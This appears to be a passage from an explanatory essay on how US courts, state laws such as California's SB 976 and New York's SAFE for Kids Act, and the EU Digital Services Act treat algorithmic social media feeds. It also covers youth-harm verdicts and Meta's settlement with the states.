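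TikTok's For You page is close to the kind of feed the Supreme Court declined to address in *Moody*, yet the Third Circuit relied on *Moody* in *Anderson*. It reasoned that, according to the complaint, TikTok's algorithm also used Nylah's age and other demographic details. This distinction is weak, because a model can use someone's age to predict what they will watch without applying any standard to the videos.

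### California's definition of an addictive feed

California's SB 976, passed in 2024, prohibits platforms from giving an "addictive feed" to users they know are under 18 unless a parent consents. As Judge Davila (2026) explained in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, the definition covers feeds that select or order users' posts "based, in whole or in part, on information provided by the user", or on other information associated with the user or their device. Its exceptions include posts from a creator the user "expressly and unambiguously" asked to see.

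The table applies these rules to a 15-year-old whose parents have not consented.

| Feed | Restricted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts, newest first | No | The teenager asked for these accounts' posts. |
| Followed accounts, ranked by past likes and comments | Yes | The order depends on the teenager's behaviour. |
| Strangers' posts, most popular first | No | The platform uses no information about the teenager. |
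| Strangers' posts, chosen from viewing history | Yes | The selection depends on the teenager's behaviour. |
| Private messages | No | The law exempts direct communication. |

The second row would include the Facebook feed of 2013, even though every post in it came through the user's connections. SB 976 distinguishes what users ask for from what a platform infers, whether the posts come from friends or strangers. A teenager could ask to see her cousin's posts first, but the platform couldn't put them first based on how often she liked them.

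Parents can also limit how long a child spends on an addictive feed, with a default of one hour a day. From 2027, platforms must follow state rules for working out which users are minors.

### Is a personalised feed a mirror?

Meta, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, asked Judge Davila to block the restrictions on personalised feeds. They argued that such a feed expresses a message, roughly that the company thinks the user will find the posts in it interesting. Davila refused on 5 August 2026. He ruled that the companies were unlikely to show that their feeds were expressive, and called a personalised feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests.

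His reasoning can be put as a sentence with a blank: "We are showing you ___ because you will find it interesting." When a company bans nudity, its staff decide what can go in the blank. When the company personalises a feed, a model fills the blank differently for each user. It recommends cat videos to people it predicts will find them interesting, whether or not the company's board thinks cats are good.

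A legal scholar writing for AEI, a Washington think tank, calls the distinction between moderating content and personalising feeds "tenuous". Feeds certainly do more than mirror users' behaviour, because engineers choose how much each predicted action counts.

But Davila found that when engineers choose a goal such as engagement, that choice does not by itself express anything. This is a better argument than the mirror one. An engineer who gives replies more weight can change what millions of people see without having an opinion about any of the posts. A company that demoted posts for being cruel would be judging their content, and would have a stronger claim to protection.

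Aaron Mackey of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (2026) that the law also violates teenagers' own right to receive what other users say. The chronological feed that remains shows a teenager the accounts she already follows but gives her less help finding people she has never heard of.

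In August, Davila again refused to pause the law, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. The companies asked the Ninth Circuit to block it in September, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026). California filed its response on 6 October. The same three companies have sued over AB 1709, a newer California law that bans addictive feeds and other addictive features for minors, according to EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge*.

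### New York's rules

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, defines an addictive feed in a similar way. The definition covers feeds that select or prioritise posts based on "information associated with the user or the user's device", and it also makes an exception for accounts the user has subscribed to. The state published its final rules on 28 July 2026, and they take effect on 25 January 2027.

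*NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026) reports that adults will have to prove their age to keep scrolling through a personalised feed. They won't have to show an identity document. One company that offers age checks can scan a user's face or look up where else the user's email address has appeared, such as in a mortgage lender's records. The law requiring these checks is meant to limit what platforms infer about children, but it requires someone to collect or infer more about users of all ages.

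NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, calls the rules unconstitutional in *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*. New York also led 24 other states and the District of Columbia in a brief supporting California in its case.

### Can a platform have it both ways?

Platforms want First Amendment protection from laws like California's and Section 230 protection from lawsuits like Anderson's. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* describes the two protections as inversely related after *Anderson*, because a feed that counts as the platform's own speech loses Section 230 protection. The table shows how four views of what a recommendation is would affect each protection.

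| What a recommendation is | First Amendment protection? | Section 230 protection? | Who takes this view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's own speech | Yes | No | Third Circuit in *Anderson* |
| A publisher's choice among other people's posts | Yes | Yes | New York appeals court in the Buffalo cases |
| A reflection of the user's interests | No | Not decided | Davila |
| A product design | No | No | EPIC |

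The second row is the best outcome for platforms and the fourth is the worst. Davila's view could still help platforms in a lawsuit. If a feed is only a "dumb pipe" (a phrase he borrowed from a Supreme Court opinion) for other people's posts, a platform could argue that a victim can complain only about the posts, and that Section 230 covers those.

### The trials over harm to young users

Many people suing platforms avoid the question by challenging the product instead of particular posts. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's mental health by designing their services to be addictive, and awarded her $6 million. Meta argued that she had been addicted to other people's content rather than to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. A judge upheld the verdict in June, according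 to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies appealed in July.

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case the state had brought. In August, a judge there added $567 million for a youth mental health fund, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*.

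The same month, the Ninth Circuit let about 2,400 federal lawsuits over addictive design continue. Meta and other companies had argued that Section 230 protected them from these claims. The court said it was too early to appeal, because Section 230 can be a defence to liability but doesn't make companies immune from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. The first trials in lawsuits brought by school districts are due to start in February 2027.

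These cases are only partial evidence that platforms are liable for recommendations. Endless scrolling, notifications and visible like counts can all be part of an addictive service, and a friend-based feed can have them too. A verdict about the whole design doesn't establish what a platform owes someone harmed by a single recommended video, such as the one about the bakery.

### Meta's settlement with the states

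On 26 August 2026, a week into a trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Jackson's (2026) *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* reports that Meta agreed to pay up to about $17 billion and admitted no wrongdoing. Of that, $12 billion is guaranteed. Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* reports that some further payments and some stricter limits on teenagers' use depend on whether rivals come under similar rules.

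The full $17 billion settlement is about a month of Meta's revenue, which was $201 billion in 2025 (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). A federal judge has approved the deal with the 29 states in the case before her.

Meta must let teenagers switch to a chronological feed that isn't personalised, and parents can make that feed the default. EPIC considers the terms an improvement but notes that many overlap with state laws or features Meta says it already offers. If teenagers leave their settings alone as often as adults do, an optional feed will change little for most of them.

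The deal's most unusual term gives an independent auditor access to Meta's data, systems, records and staff. The auditor will report to a committee of state attorneys general, and the public will get summaries of its findings, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Most of Meta's obligations last ten years, but according to EPIC the auditing lasts five. Only the governments and courts involved can enforce the deal, so it gives parents no new right to sue if their children still get harmful videos.

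### The European approach

European Union law would not make the platform automatically liable for the bakery video either. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform is not liable for a user's illegal post unless it knows about the post and fails to act quickly. In a 2021 copyright case decided under an earlier version of this rule, the EU's Court of Justice held that automatically recommending videos to suit users' tastes does not by itself give a platform that knowledge. The bakery's best option is to report the video.

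The EU's Digital Services Act regulates the recommendation system as a whole. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language the "main parameters" of their recommendation systems, including which criteria matter most and why. If a platform offers several kinds of feed, it must let users switch between them easily from the place where they see the posts.

Article 38 applies only to the largest platforms and search engines. They must offer at least one version of each recommendation system that is "not based on profiling". Profiling means automatically evaluating someone's characteristics, such as their interests or behaviour. That version need not show friends' posts. TikTok's, for example, shows videos that are popular locally and around the world.

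Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram users had trouble finding the feeds without profiling, and because the apps switched back to the profiled feed when reopened. On 2 October 2025, weeks before a Dutch general election, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to remember each user's choice. It gave Meta two weeks to comply and set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

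The order applied only in the Netherlands, and the maximum penalty was tiny for Meta. But a small organisation won it in fast-track proceedings without access to Meta's code, because anyone could open the app and see that it did not keep the user's choice.

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, has moved more slowly. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers, not for the feed. In January 2026 it extended an investigation of X to cover the platform's switch to a Grok-based recommendation system. In February it reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the law, citing its personalised recommendations, endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. TikTok can contest this view before the Commission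 makes a final decision. Fines under the DSA can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

### Has accountability disappeared?

When a model replaces a friend's choice, Ana loses someone she can question or embarrass. Much less changes legally, because the cousin was almost never responsible under the law for resharing. Even in a friend-based feed, the platform decided how prominently to show the cousin's post.

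Recommendation can make responsibility easier to assign, because one company decides who sees a post. If 5,000 people each reshare the bakery video to their friends, each does a little of the damage, and the bakery could hardly pursue them all even if Section 230 allowed it. A company whose model shows the video to the same audience is easy to find, and it has a legal department and records of every view. It can also change the system for everyone at once. Meta's settlement covers teenagers in almost every state, which no agreement with individual resharers could have done.

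How easily anyone can enforce a rule against that company depends on what the rule requires:

- **A visible feature.** A user can check whether an app remembers a choice of feed, as in the Dutch case.
- **A limit on the data behind a feed.** A feed that secretly used viewing history could look much like one that didn't. Researchers could check with two audit accounts that follow the same people but watch different videos, since both should see the same posts in a chronological feed.
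- **A limit on harm.** To show that a system keeps recommending dangerous videos to children, a regulator needs records of what the platform showed them. The settlement's auditor can ask for these, and the DSA gives researchers a route to them too.

The bakery has none of these powers. It would probably need a court order for the platform's records to find out how many of its neighbours saw the video because the platform recommended it. Courts that apply Section 230 to recommendations usually dismiss such cases before that stage, so the bakery would lose its claim without seeing the records.
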